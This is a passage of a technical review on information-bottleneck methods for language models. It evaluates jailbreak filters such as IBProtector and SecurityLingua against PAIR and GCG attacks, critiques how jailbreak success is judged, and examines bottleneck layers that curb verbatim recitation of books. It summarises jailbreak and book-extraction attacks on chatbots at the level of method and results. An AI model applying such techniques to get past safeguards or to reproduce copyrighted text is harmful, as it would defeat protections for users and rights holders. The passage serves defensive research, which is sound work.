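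The masked text can keep far more information than the penalty indicates, so the penalty is not an upper bound on the information kept. If a prompt has 20 words, each drawn at random from a list of 1,000, each word carries about 10 bits. If the filter flips a fair coin to decide whether to keep each word, the mask is independent of the prompt and the penalty is zero. Yet the masked text reveals ten of the words on average, or about 100 bits, which is half the information in the prompt.

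The derivation can be repaired. Choose a prior that first draws a mask at rate r and then fills the kept positions from some reference language model q. As long as the full stop marks only masked tokens, the KL divergence works out as

mask penalty + average of −ln q(kept words)

The second part grows with every word kept, so it penalises length, which IBProtector does not. It would be especially large for a GCG string, to which any language model assigns low probability, but also large for rare and informative words in an honest question. Liu and colleagues had noticed a similar problem, that minimising mutual information can favour common words such as "the" over words that carry the meaning. Their penalty avoids this by ignoring the words altogether. That may be a sensible design for a filter, but it means that IBProtector borrows the form of the bottleneck without bounding its compression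 term.

The filter did not remove much. By two measures of text similarity, its masked prompts were about as close to the originals as prompts with 10% of the text masked at random, although r was 0.5.

### Results on LLaMA-2 and Vicuna

Liu and colleagues tested the filter in 2024 on two open chatbots, Vicuna with 13 billion parameters and LLaMA-2 with 7 billion. They took the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and used PAIR and GCG to turn each into an attack prompt. For each method, they used 400 prompts for training and 120 for testing. The table gives attack success rates, the share of test prompts that counted as getting a harmful answer.

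| Defence | Vicuna, PAIR | Vicuna, GCG | LLaMA-2, PAIR | LLaMA-2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning the chatbot | 62.5% | 32.5% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| SmoothLLM, one copy | 68.3% | 24.2% | 43.3% | 4.2% |
| RA-LLM, one copy | 34.2% | 8.3% | 40.0% | 4.2% |
| Semantic smoothing, one copy | 20.0% | 1.7% | 40.8% | 10.0% |
| IBProtector | 19.2% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.8% |

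With 120 prompts per test, the difference between 19.2% and 20.0% on Vicuna is one prompt, 23 successful attacks against 24. The 95% confidence interval around 23 in 120 is about 13% to 27%. Semantic smoothing, which here asked a language model to summarise the prompt, was therefore as good as IBProtector on Vicuna. IBProtector had a real advantage against PAIR on LLaMA-2, where 20 attacks succeeded, compared with 48 for the next-best defence. For GCG on LLaMA-2, the counts were one and five, too few to show which method is better.

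For the fine-tuning row, Liu and colleagues trained the chatbot itself on the same 1,200 prompts and responses. It did much worse than IBProtector, so access to labelled attacks does not by itself explain IBProtector's results. They did not compare the filter with a harm detector trained on those prompts, which would have been the closest alternative because the ideal summary of an attack is a verdict that the prompt is harmful.

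It is also unclear how much the compression penalty contributes. Liu and colleagues point out that the filter would still mask tokens if α, the weight on the penalty, were zero, because masking part of an attack makes the expected refusal more likely. The prediction terms alone could therefore produce a low attack success rate. When α was very large, the masked text no longer predicted the right response, and the chatbot answered far fewer ordinary questions.

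Running the rival defences with one altered copy per prompt puts some of them at a disadvantage, including SmoothLLM, which normally uses about ten. In a later test on GPT-3.5 (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025, *SecurityLingua*), ordinary SmoothLLM cut the success rate of PAIR from 71% to 5%. The model and the scoring differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but random masking can probably do better than the 68.3% in the table.

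To check whether the filter harmed ordinary use, Liu and colleagues asked the models 230 trivia questions. Vicuna answered 97.8% without the filter and 96.5% with it, a loss of three questions. LLaMA-2 went from 98.7% to 97.0%, a loss of four. Any reply without a refusal phrase counted as an answer, even if it was wrong. The questions also resemble the harmless part of the training set. In another test, of 100 harmless questions containing mild swear words, IBProtector and most of the other filters had little effect on the share answered. Neither test covered long documents or computer code, where one missing token can change the meaning.

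The filter raised the average time per prompt from 4.59 to 4.89 seconds, while semantic smoothing took 9.28 seconds even with one copy. Training the filter took 15 to 25 minutes. A larger filter model did not help significantly.

### When the chatbot no longer understands

Heavy masking can stop an attack merely by making the prompt meaningless. When Liu and colleagues lowered r, the filter replaced more tokens, and both the attack success rate and the share of trivia questions answered fell. They warn that a chatbot given such a prompt may apologise and say the request is unclear.

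Their scoring counts such a reply as a successful defence because it treats an attack as having failed if the reply contains any phrase from a fixed list, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". The scoring therefore doesn't distinguish between a chatbot that recognised a crime and one that received only fragments and full stops.

In one published example, the PAIR prompt was by then far removed from any harmful request and asked how to make one's creative work easy to find online. Without the filter, LLaMA-2 gave ordinary advice about choosing a platform. With the filter, it replied that the question was unclear and could be harmful, and declined to help. Under the phrase list, the advice counts as a successful attack and the refusal as a successful defence, though a reader would more likely call the advice harmless and the refusal a failure to help.

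Changing the filler that replaces masked tokens gives more systematic evidence:

| Filler | Vicuna: PAIR success | Vicuna: trivia answered | LLaMA-2: PAIR success | LLaMA-2: trivia answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 19.2% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 97.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 16.7% | 96.1% | 10.8% | 95.7% |
| Marker for an unknown token | 12.5% | 92.6% | 8.3% | 92.2% |
| Space | 5.8% | 92.6% | 28.3% | 97.8% |
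| Random token | 2.5% | 89.6% | 1.7% | 67.4% |

Random tokens gave the best defence on both chatbots but interfered most with harmless questions, and LLaMA-2 failed to answer a third of the trivia questions. On both models, the fillers that let fewer attacks through also tended to block more harmless questions, as one would expect if part of the protection comes from making prompts hard to read. Liu and colleagues applied a rank test across all their measures and found no significant difference between fillers. But the test compares rankings over only a few measures, and the gap between 23 and 3 successful attacks out of 120 is far too large to be chance.

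### What counts as a successful attack

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that work on the prompt, defines the attack success rate as the number of jailbroken conversations divided by the total. Deciding which conversations count as jailbroken is hard. Checking replies against a list of refusal phrases can err in both directions, because a confused reply may contain an apology and a reply without one may still be useless to the attacker.

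The IBProtector results show a sign of the second error. Besides using the phrase list, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). PAIR succeeded 67.5% of the time against undefended LLaMA-2, but the average GPT-4 score was only 1.6. Since failed attacks score at least 1, the successful ones averaged at most about 1.9. A score of 2 means a cautious or general reply with nothing plainly objectionable, so most of the attacks that IBProtector stopped on LLaMA-2 may have done little harm anyway. On Vicuna the same calculation gives at most about 3.3, so the filter had more harm to prevent there.

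In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions, sent the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini and discarded replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry". People then labelled 330 of the remaining replies, counting a reply as a success only if the model had understood the harmful question and answered it completely. The reported accuracy and recall figures imply that 73 of the 330, or 22%, met this standard. A rule based on the same phrases would have counted all 330 as successes.

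More elaborate judges disagreed widely on these replies. One marked almost everything as a success and was right 29% of the time. Another was right 81% of the time but found only a quarter of the real successes. A method that relies on Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, found none of the successes. *Breaking the Assumptions* also uses a version of Llama Guard, but adds a written standard for what counts as compliance and has three people check a sample of the verdicts. Two studies that use different judges can therefore report very different success rates for the same attack.

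JailMeter is a judge for replies and does not defend a model. Huang and colleagues describe it as inspired by the information bottleneck. One language-model agent splits the reply into pieces and another picks out those that bear on the harmful question. Two more agents score the selection from 0 to 1, for relevance to the question and for conciseness. The selection is then revised for as long as this number rises:

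relevance − β·(1 − conciseness)

A selection with relevance 0.9 and conciseness 0.6 would score 0.7 at β = 0.5. The formula has the same form as the bottleneck objective, with β weighting compression, but a language model assigns both the relevance and conciseness scores. JailMeter cites the information bottleneck but does not optimise it. The procedure does not estimate or bound mutual information, and Huang and colleagues call it heuristic.

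JailMeter nevertheless agreed with the human labels on 97.3% of the 330 replies. Its final agent alone, without evidence selection, reached 87.9%. Removing only the conciseness score, the part that resembles compression, lowered agreement to 91.5%, or about 19 fewer correct verdicts. This tests such a term more directly than IBProtector's main comparison does. The 97.3% figure may overstate JailMeter's advantage over rival judges, since its instructions follow the same definition of success as the human labels, while the rivals were built for other definitions.

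Huang and colleagues then used a smaller model trained on JailMeter's verdicts to retest the 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. Success rates were also low on some smaller models, because they could not follow the attacks' complicated instructions and gave irrelevant answers.

### New attacks, other models and persistent attackers

IBProtector was trained on two kinds of attack, so Liu and colleagues tested whether it also worked on prompts produced by three other methods, 185 for Vicuna and 138 for LLaMA-2. It cut the attack success rate from 88.6% to 18.9% on Vicuna and from 29.0% to 0.7% on LLaMA-2. The best competing defences reached 26.8% and 2.2%. SmoothLLM, using one altered copy of each prompt, lowered the rate only to 81.1% on Vicuna and raised it to 35.5% on LLaMA-2.

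This is good evidence that the filter learned something more general than the quirks of PAIR and GCG, though the size of its advantage depends on the judge. GPT-4 rated three of the rivals, including the fine-tuned chatbot, slightly better than IBProtector on the Vicuna prompts.

The filter trained for Vicuna-13B also made PAIR prompts less successful against six other chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the attacks had little success on the closed models even without it. In a separate test on GPT-4 with 50 encoded harmful requests, filtering cut the success rate from 56% to 24% for a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and from 30% to 18% for Morse code. However, Liu and colleagues applied the filters before encoding the text. In real use a filter would receive the encoded message, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work against ciphers.

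All of these attacks were fixed in advance. A real attacker can see that a prompt has failed and try another. Liu and colleagues simulated this by running PAIR against the defended chatbot, with up to 20 rounds of revision for each of 50 harmful requests:

| Defence | Vicuna: attacks that succeeded | Vicuna: average rounds | LLaMA-2: attacks that succeeded | LLaMA-2: average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
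| None | 92% | 6.1 | 52% | 13.8 |
| Semantic smoothing, one copy | 86% | 8.4 | 44% | 14.3 |
| IBProtector | 52% | 15.6 | 36% | 16.2 |

IBProtector made attacks slower and less successful. On Vicuna, it blocked far more attacks than semantic smoothing, which had matched it on fixed prompts, but more than half of the requests still got past it, compared with 19.2% in the fixed-prompt test. On LLaMA-2, the two defences differed by four requests out of 50.

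The simulated attacker worked only from the chatbot's replies. A harder test would give the attacker a copy of the filter, so that they could search for prompts that get past both the filter and the chatbot. There appear to be no independent tests of IBProtector, on current models or with a stricter judge. The comparison in *SecurityLingua* a year later includes five other defences but not IBProtector.

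### Compression without a bottleneck

SecurityLingua also shortens a prompt to its essential request, but it gives the chatbot the original prompt as well. A small transformer estimates the probability that each word is part of the user's real intention, and the words above 0.5 form a short extract. SecurityLingua adds this extract to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message, as a description of what the user wants. Because the original prompt is unchanged, a mistake by the transformer cannot delete part of an honest question.

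Li and colleagues trained the compressor on about 221,000 examples, nearly half of them malicious. Other language models produced the training pairs, either by shortening a long prompt to its intention or by expanding a short request. GPT-4o refused to process 73.7% of the malicious prompts, so a more permissive model handled most of those. An algorithm then matched each short version to its long one and labelled every word in the long version "keep" or "discard".

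The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on those labels. It has no trade-off weight, no penalty for information kept about the prompt and no term for the chatbot's response. SecurityLingua does not optimise an information bottleneck or use the idea to justify its method. The short versions written by language models determine what its compressor treats as relevant, whereas IBProtector infers this from the responses that a prompt should produce. Because training never involves the protected chatbot, SecurityLingua's compressor also works with closed models.

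Li and colleagues tested it on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with four kinds of attack:

| Defence | Average attack success | GPT-4's average score on four ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 69.7 |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 58.0 |
| Trained jailbreak detector | 6% | 68.6 |
| Erase-and-check | 4% | 69.3 |
| SecurityLingua | 1% | 72.0 |

Erase-and-check removes parts of the prompt and has another model inspect what remains. SecurityLingua added about 25 milliseconds and 32 tokens per prompt, while SmoothLLM added 4,260 tokens. The jailbreak detector did well on most attacks but let through 21% of the strongest kind on GPT-4, where SecurityLingua let through 3%. The IBProtector experiments did not include a comparison with this kind of detector.

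These results suggest that a defence can leave the misleading text in place if something points out the request. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation of their own filter, which is that highlighting the harmful part lets the chatbot's safety training take over. Shortening a prompt does not always make the request stand out. In one example from Li and colleagues, a general-purpose compressor gave much of its weight to the cover story, while the one trained on malicious prompts picked out the request.

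The figures don't show whether SecurityLingua or IBProtector works better, because the two studies measured very different attack success rates without a defence. Li and colleagues report that PAIR never succeeded against undefended Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, while Liu and colleagues report a 67.5% success rate for the same attack on a chatbot of the same family and size. The two teams used different attack prompts and different judges, and the gap between their baselines is larger than the effect of most defences in either study.

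A more recent filter, described in *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts* (2026), does use mutual information. It splits the representation of a prompt into a benign part and an adversarial part, and training minimises the mutual information between them. A small classifier then checks for hostile intent. An information bottleneck would instead minimise the information that a summary keeps about the whole prompt, so this method separates the contents of a prompt without necessarily compressing them.

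## Reducing word-for-word recall of training text

IBProtector compresses a prompt before the chatbot reads it. El Zein and colleagues put a bottleneck at the other end of the model, just before it chooses the next token, to stop it from reciting books in its training data. In tests on 14 books, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recited about 75% fewer passages with the bottleneck. But adding an ordinary layer without a bottleneck achieved about 60% of that reduction, so it is unclear how much the compression contributed.

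### Memorisation and extraction

Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK* that language models memorise facts, ideas and writing styles as well as exact wording. Much of this is useful. Here, "memorisation" refers only to exact wording. An ideal filter would let a model explain the plot of *Animal Farm* but not write out its chapters.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode the passage in some form. Extraction happens when the model writes the passage out. Extraction is good evidence of memorisation, but a model can also memorise text that no known prompt makes it produce.

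To measure extraction, one splits a passage from the training data into an opening and a continuation with tokens s₁ to sₙ. The extraction probability is the chance that the model, given the opening, writes exactly that continuation:

p = P(s₁ | opening) · P(s₂ | opening, s₁) · … · P(sₙ | opening, s₁…sₙ₋₁)

A single pass through the passage gives the probability of every token, so there is no need to sample thousands of outputs. The extraction probability is the product of these token probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the extraction probability is about 0.5%.

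Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it is at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold on a 50-token continuation, the model must give each correct token an average probability of about 87% (the geometric mean), far higher than the predictability of ordinary prose would allow. They checked the threshold on books published after the models were trained. In one recent novel, no continuation reached even a one-in-a-quadrillion probability, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations.

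Shorter continuations are weaker evidence of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. With continuations of 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall was predictable text. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. They argue that any claim of extraction needs a comparison with similar text the model has never seen.

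### How much models can recite

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open models and found that most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. The main exception was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Passages with an extraction probability of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with at least 50% covered 43%. Given the first few words of the first chapter, the model could reproduce nearly the whole book. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that the test books came from, so an average would not show how much it had memorised of particular books.

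Commercial chatbots' safeguards against recitation do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four chatbots in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each chatbot the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of one Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

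Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after a jailbreak that tried many scrambled versions of the instruction. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run $2.44. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. The results still show that a model trained to refuse can have most of a novel in its weights.

### A bottleneck before the output layer

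El Zein and colleagues use a design that Henderson and Fehr (2022) introduced in *A Variational AutoEncoder for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*. InfoRM's bottleneck compresses a whole response into a fixed number of coordinates, but a transformer represents text as one vector per token, so its representation grows with the text. "Nonparametric" here means that the number of vectors has no fixed limit. The nonparametric bottleneck can restrict both how much information each vector carries and how many vectors are used.

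It works as follows:

1. The original model, whose weights stay frozen, reads the text so far and computes a final hidden representation for each token.
2. From each of these, the new layer computes the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution and a positive number, the pseudo-count. It also adds one Gaussian from the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1, which contains no information about the text.
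3. During training, the layer draws one random vector from each Gaussian. It also draws a random set of weights, one per vector, that add up to 1.
4. An attention step combines the vectors, with more influence for those with larger weights, and a small network processes the result.
5. The model's original output layer, also frozen, turns this result into next-token probabilities.

The random weights in step 3 follow a Dirichlet distribution defined by the pseudo-counts. With pseudo-counts of 6, 3 and 1, the weights average 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the first typically varies by about 0.15. Pseudo-counts of 600, 300 and 100 give the same averages, but the first weight varies by only about 0.015. Smaller pseudo-counts therefore make the weights noisier, and a pseudo-count of zero removes a vector.

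The training loss has three parts:

prediction loss + λ_G · Gaussian penalty + λ_D · Dirichlet penalty

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The other two are compression penalties, each a KL divergence from the prior. One discourages precise vectors, and the other discourages precise weights and pushes some pseudo-counts towards zero. El Zein and colleagues set the penalties' trade-off coefficients, λ_G and λ_D, to 0.001 each.

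Training changes only the new layer, which on Llama-3.1-8B has 251 million parameters, about 3% of the model's total. The training data are reasoning and instruction-following examples, so nobody has to list the books that the model should stop reciting. El Zein and colleagues expect recitation to depend on fine detail in the hidden representations, which the penalties should remove because the model does not need it for the training examples.

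As a control, they trained an ordinary transformer layer in the same place on the same data, without the penalties. This is useful because any new layer between a model and its output is likely to disturb memorised text.

### Fewer extracted passages

The table gives the number of passages with an extraction probability of at least 0.1%. The last row gives the total across all the books tested (14 books for Llama-3.1-8B and seven for Qwen3-8B).

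| Book | Llama: original | Llama: ordinary layer | Llama: bottleneck | Qwen: original | Qwen: ordinary layer | Qwen: bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 | 32 | 18 | 11 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 | 94 | 64 | 14 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 | 103 | 67 | 42 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 | 600 | 260 | 122 |
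| All books | 8,794 | 4,686 | 2,145 | 975 | 486 | 222 |

Both models recalled the fewest passages word for word from every book when they had the bottleneck. The ordinary layer roughly halved the total, and the bottleneck halved it again. The bottleneck's advantage over the ordinary layer varied a great deal between books. On Llama, the count for *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* fell from 129 passages with the ordinary layer to 16 with the bottleneck, but the count for *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* fell only from 129 to 126.

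These counts are of overlapping 100-token windows that start every 10 tokens, so one long memorised stretch is counted many times. The counts also depend on how each window is split into an opening and a continuation. El Zein and colleagues tried several splits for two of the books, and the main counts match only the split with an 80-token opening and a 20-token continuation. With a 20-token continuation, a passage reaches the 0.1% threshold at an average probability of 71% per token, instead of 87%.

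That is a much easier test to pass than the standard 50/50 split. With the 80/20 split, the original Llama model recited 320 passages of *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, compared with 187 with the ordinary layer and 163 with the bottleneck. With the 50/50 split, the counts were 15, 2 and 1. By this usual measure, the original model recited little of the book, and the ordinary layer removed nearly as much recall as the bottleneck.

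### The cost in ability and speed

El Zein and colleagues ran six benchmarks on each version:

| Benchmark | Llama: original | Llama: ordinary layer | Llama: bottleneck | Qwen: original | Qwen: ordinary layer | Qwen: bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.0 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected MMLU) | 25.8 | 36.7 | 28.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
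| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 36.2 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 29.8 | 33.8 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 24.7 | 28.8 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 36.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 42.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 90.3 |

Qwen lost little, while Llama lost about four points on MMLU and MMLU-Pro with either layer. Llama's loss therefore seems to come from adding and training a layer, whether or not it compresses. Llama's IFEval score rose with both layers, probably because the training data includes instruction-following examples.

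Some of the scores are hard to interpret. The original Llama scored 64.0 on MMLU but 25.8 on the corrected version of the same test, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Qwen, by contrast, scored 26 points higher on the corrected version. Differences in how the tests were run or scored are a more likely cause of these gaps than differences in knowledge, so small changes in the table are weak evidence of preserved ability.

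The bottleneck also slows the model. Time per token rose from 14.30 to 15.68 milliseconds on Llama (9.7%) and from 20.30 to 22.12 on Qwen (9.0%). Training took about 8 hours, roughly 20% longer than for the ordinary layer.

### No noise when the model writes

The KL penalties limit the information in the random vectors, and that limit depends on the noise. But the layer draws random vectors only during training. When the model writes text, the layer uses the mean of each Gaussian and the average weights, without noise, so the penalties don't limit how much information the means can carry.

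The layer may still discard detail, because training under noise can teach it to rely on coarse features and give some tokens almost no weight. Fehr and Henderson (2023), in *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*, describe another way in which a layer without random draws can blur its input. In their version, the attention step returns a mixture of the stored mean μ and the query u, the vector with which the model looks things up:

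(σ²·u + √d·μ) / (σ² + √d)

Here σ² is the learned variance and d is the number of coordinates. When the variance is near zero, the result is just μ, as in ordinary attention. When the variance is larger, the query replaces more of the stored detail. Fehr and Henderson raised the variance in existing models without retraining them, and this often improved summaries of unfamiliar kinds of text.

Compressing information during training could plausibly make a model recite less of its training text afterwards. But the bottleneck differs from the ordinary layer in its noise, its penalties, its form of attention and, slightly, its size. El Zein and colleagues didn't test a version with the noise but no penalties, or try a range of penalty weights, so we can't tell from their comparison which of these differences produced the extra reduction.

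### The same layer with the noise left on

The same research group has also used the bottleneck for privacy, this time leaving the noise on. In *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, El Zein and Henderson (2026) consider a text owner who wants to share text for machine learning without revealing what it says. A small language model, BERT, turns the text into vectors, the bottleneck adds noise, and the owner shares only the noisy vectors.

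They also removed the skip connection, a standard shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output. If it stayed, the original vectors could bypass the noise. El Zein and colleagues mention no such change in their work on recitation. If their layer has a skip connection, the penalties do not cover everything that reaches the output, even during training.

To measure privacy, El Zein and Henderson ask how easily an observer could tell from the noisy vectors which of two texts produced them. They use the Rényi divergence between the two distributions:

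D_λ(Q‖Q′) = 1/(λ − 1) · log ∫ Q(z) · [Q(z)/Q′(z)]^(λ−1) dz

Larger values of the order λ, which is not a trade-off weight here, put more emphasis on the most revealing draws. As λ approaches 1, the formula becomes the KL divergence. They used λ = 1.1 and reported the divergence for the worst pair of texts in the test set. A divergence of zero would mean that the vectors give no clue to which text was used.

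The method reached 83.0% accuracy, with a worst-case divergence of 0.34, on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. A separate Gaussian bottleneck for each token gave 81.1% accuracy and a divergence of 1.20, and fixed noise on a single summary vector gave 82.4% and 2.98. Ordinary BERT with no protection scored 81.2%. Controlling the noise across the whole set of vectors seems to work better than treating each vector separately, at least on this measure.

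The formal guarantee is weaker than a reader might infer from these numbers. El Zein and Henderson convert the divergence into a privacy budget ε. Apart from a small chance of failure, the probability of any output can differ by a factor of up to e^ε between a given text and a typical one. Their ε of 10.7 allows a factor of about 44,000.

A second weakness is that the penalties discourage large means and small variances but set no firm limit on either. El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *Nonparametric Variational Differential Privacy via Embedding Parameter Clipping*, therefore set hard limits. They cap the length of each mean vector, keep each standard deviation above about 0.3 times that of the prior, and hold the pseudo-counts within a fixed range. On the sentence test, the worst-case divergence fell from 0.34 to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.6%. The budget ε fell only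 from 10.7 to 10.6, so most of it apparently comes from the conversion and not from differences between the texts.

Leaving the noise on is probably easier in these tasks than in generating text. A classifier makes one decision from many noisy vectors, while a chatbot chooses hundreds of tokens in a row, and each mistake becomes part of the text it continues.

### Does the model forget books or just lose confidence?

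A layer can lower extraction probabilities even if it affects memorised text no more than other text. If it reduces the probability of every correct token by 10%, in memorised text or not, a 20-token continuation keeps 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its original probability. A passage at 0.5% would drop to 0.06% and no longer be counted.

A small drop in each token's probability could account for a large drop in the average extraction probability. For *Animal Farm* on Llama, the average over all windows fell from 0.0105 to 0.0005, a factor of about 21. If these windows also used 20-token continuations, lowering every token's probability by 14% would be enough to produce that fall.

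A loss of this kind might not show up in the benchmarks, because a model can be less confident on a multiple-choice test and still rank the right option first. It would show up in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between. Reducing the probability of every correct token by 14% would raise perplexity by 16%. El Zein and colleagues do not report perplexity on unseen text, so this explanation has not been ruled out.

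The layer clearly affects some texts more than others. On Llama, the average fell by a factor of 3 for *Crime and Punishment* and 244 for *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. This is some evidence against a uniform loss, which would lower the average by the same factor for every book. Memorisation need not be the reason for the difference, though. Both added layers learned from reasoning and instruction-following examples, which may have made them worse at predicting fiction, and some styles of fiction more than others.

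Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues recommend a comparison that could settle this. They paired books from Llama's training data with books that the same authors published after its cutoff. One could run the original model, the ordinary layer and the bottleneck on such pairs. If the bottleneck lowered the probabilities of both books by the same factor, it would just be predicting that author's prose less well. If it lowered the older book's probability much more, that would be good evidence that it suppresses memorised text.

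### The text is still in the weights

El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes training text harder to extract but does not remove it from the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the new layer and recover the original model. The method therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

A model can also memorise much of a book even when the probability of extracting the text is low. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on *The Da Vinci Code* and a comparison book by the same author. After they removed quotations from older sources, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had higher extraction probabilities than anything in the comparison book. Yet only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

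Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text that it normally doesn't output. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes earlier work in which fine-tuning ChatGPT made it reproduce parts of *New York Times* articles. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of some books.

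Cooper rejects that headline figure because it counts matches of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and because the prompts contain detailed summaries that may give away the wording. But Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, as real extraction. El Zein and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning or a jailbreak restores word-for-word recall of the books while the bottleneck is in place.

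Other methods act on the training data or the weights. Deduplication removes repeated passages before training. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduces memorisation, but that models can also piece a passage together from near-copies that differ by a few words. Differentially private training adds noise to the weight updates to limit the influence of any one example, but it usually takes much more computing and makes the model much less accurate. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to remove specific material, which someone has to choose first.

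The bottleneck needs neither the original training data nor a list of books, and it trains in a few hours. El Zein and colleagues did not compare it with any of these alternatives, so it is unknown which best balances reducing recitation against preserving ability.

For copyright, it may matter whether the training text has been removed from the model or is only harder to extract. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that both a model's outputs and the text encoded in its weights can be infringing copies. A layer placed before the output can reduce only the copies in the outputs.

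## Fine-tuning on examples the model already knows

El Zein and colleagues treat memorisation as a problem because a model may recite the text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* that memorisation also hinders learning, because a model that already knows its fine-tuning examples gains little from ordinary training on them. Their remedy, IB-FT, adds an information bottleneck during fine-tuning. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model solved circuit-design problems on the first try 52% of the time, up from 43%. The model improved by more consistently solving problems it could already solve some of the time. The experiments do not separate the effect of compression from other possible causes.

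### The memorisation barrier

Wang and colleagues used two datasets. OriGen has about 222,000 descriptions of digital circuits, each paired with a program in the hardware language Verilog. Evol-CodeAlpaca-V1 has about 111,000 tasks in Python and other languages.

Wang and colleagues measured how familiar the examples were using Min-K% Prob, a score from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). The score is the average log-probability of the K% of tokens in a text that the model rates least likely. The idea is that unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable words. They set K to 20 and reversed the sign, so a low score means familiar text. If the two least likely tokens in a ten-token text have probabilities of 50% and 10%, the score is (0.69 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.5.

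The base models' scores on the code overlapped substantially with their scores after fine-tuning on the same code, and were clearly lower than their scores on TOFU, a set of biographies of invented authors that no model could have seen in pre-training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base models had already memorised much of the code. They call the result a memorisation barrier and compare it to a bad local optimum, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement although a better solution exists further away.

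The paper does not test this analogy directly. When a model gives the correct token a probability p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.01 for a token at 99% and 0.8 for a token at 20%. Familiar examples therefore waste computing time, but it is less obvious why they would stop a model from learning the unfamiliar ones.

Removing data provides more direct evidence. When Wang and colleagues dropped the most familiar 10% of OriGen and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on the rest, first-try accuracy rose substantially. The smaller dataset size is unlikely to explain the gain, because *OriGen* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that accuracy rose from 43.2% with 10,000 examples to 54.4% with about 180,000. But the most familiar examples may also be the simplest or most repetitive, and removing those could help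 whether or not the model had memorised them. The best share to remove was 10% for DeepSeek-Coder's first-try accuracy but about 20% for another model, CodeLlama.

Other work points the opposite way. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and found that datasets with lower perplexity under the base model generally produced larger gains. They compared whole datasets, while Wang and colleagues compared examples within one, so both findings could be true, but familiar data clearly doesn't always prevent a model from improving.

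### Familiar text or easy text?

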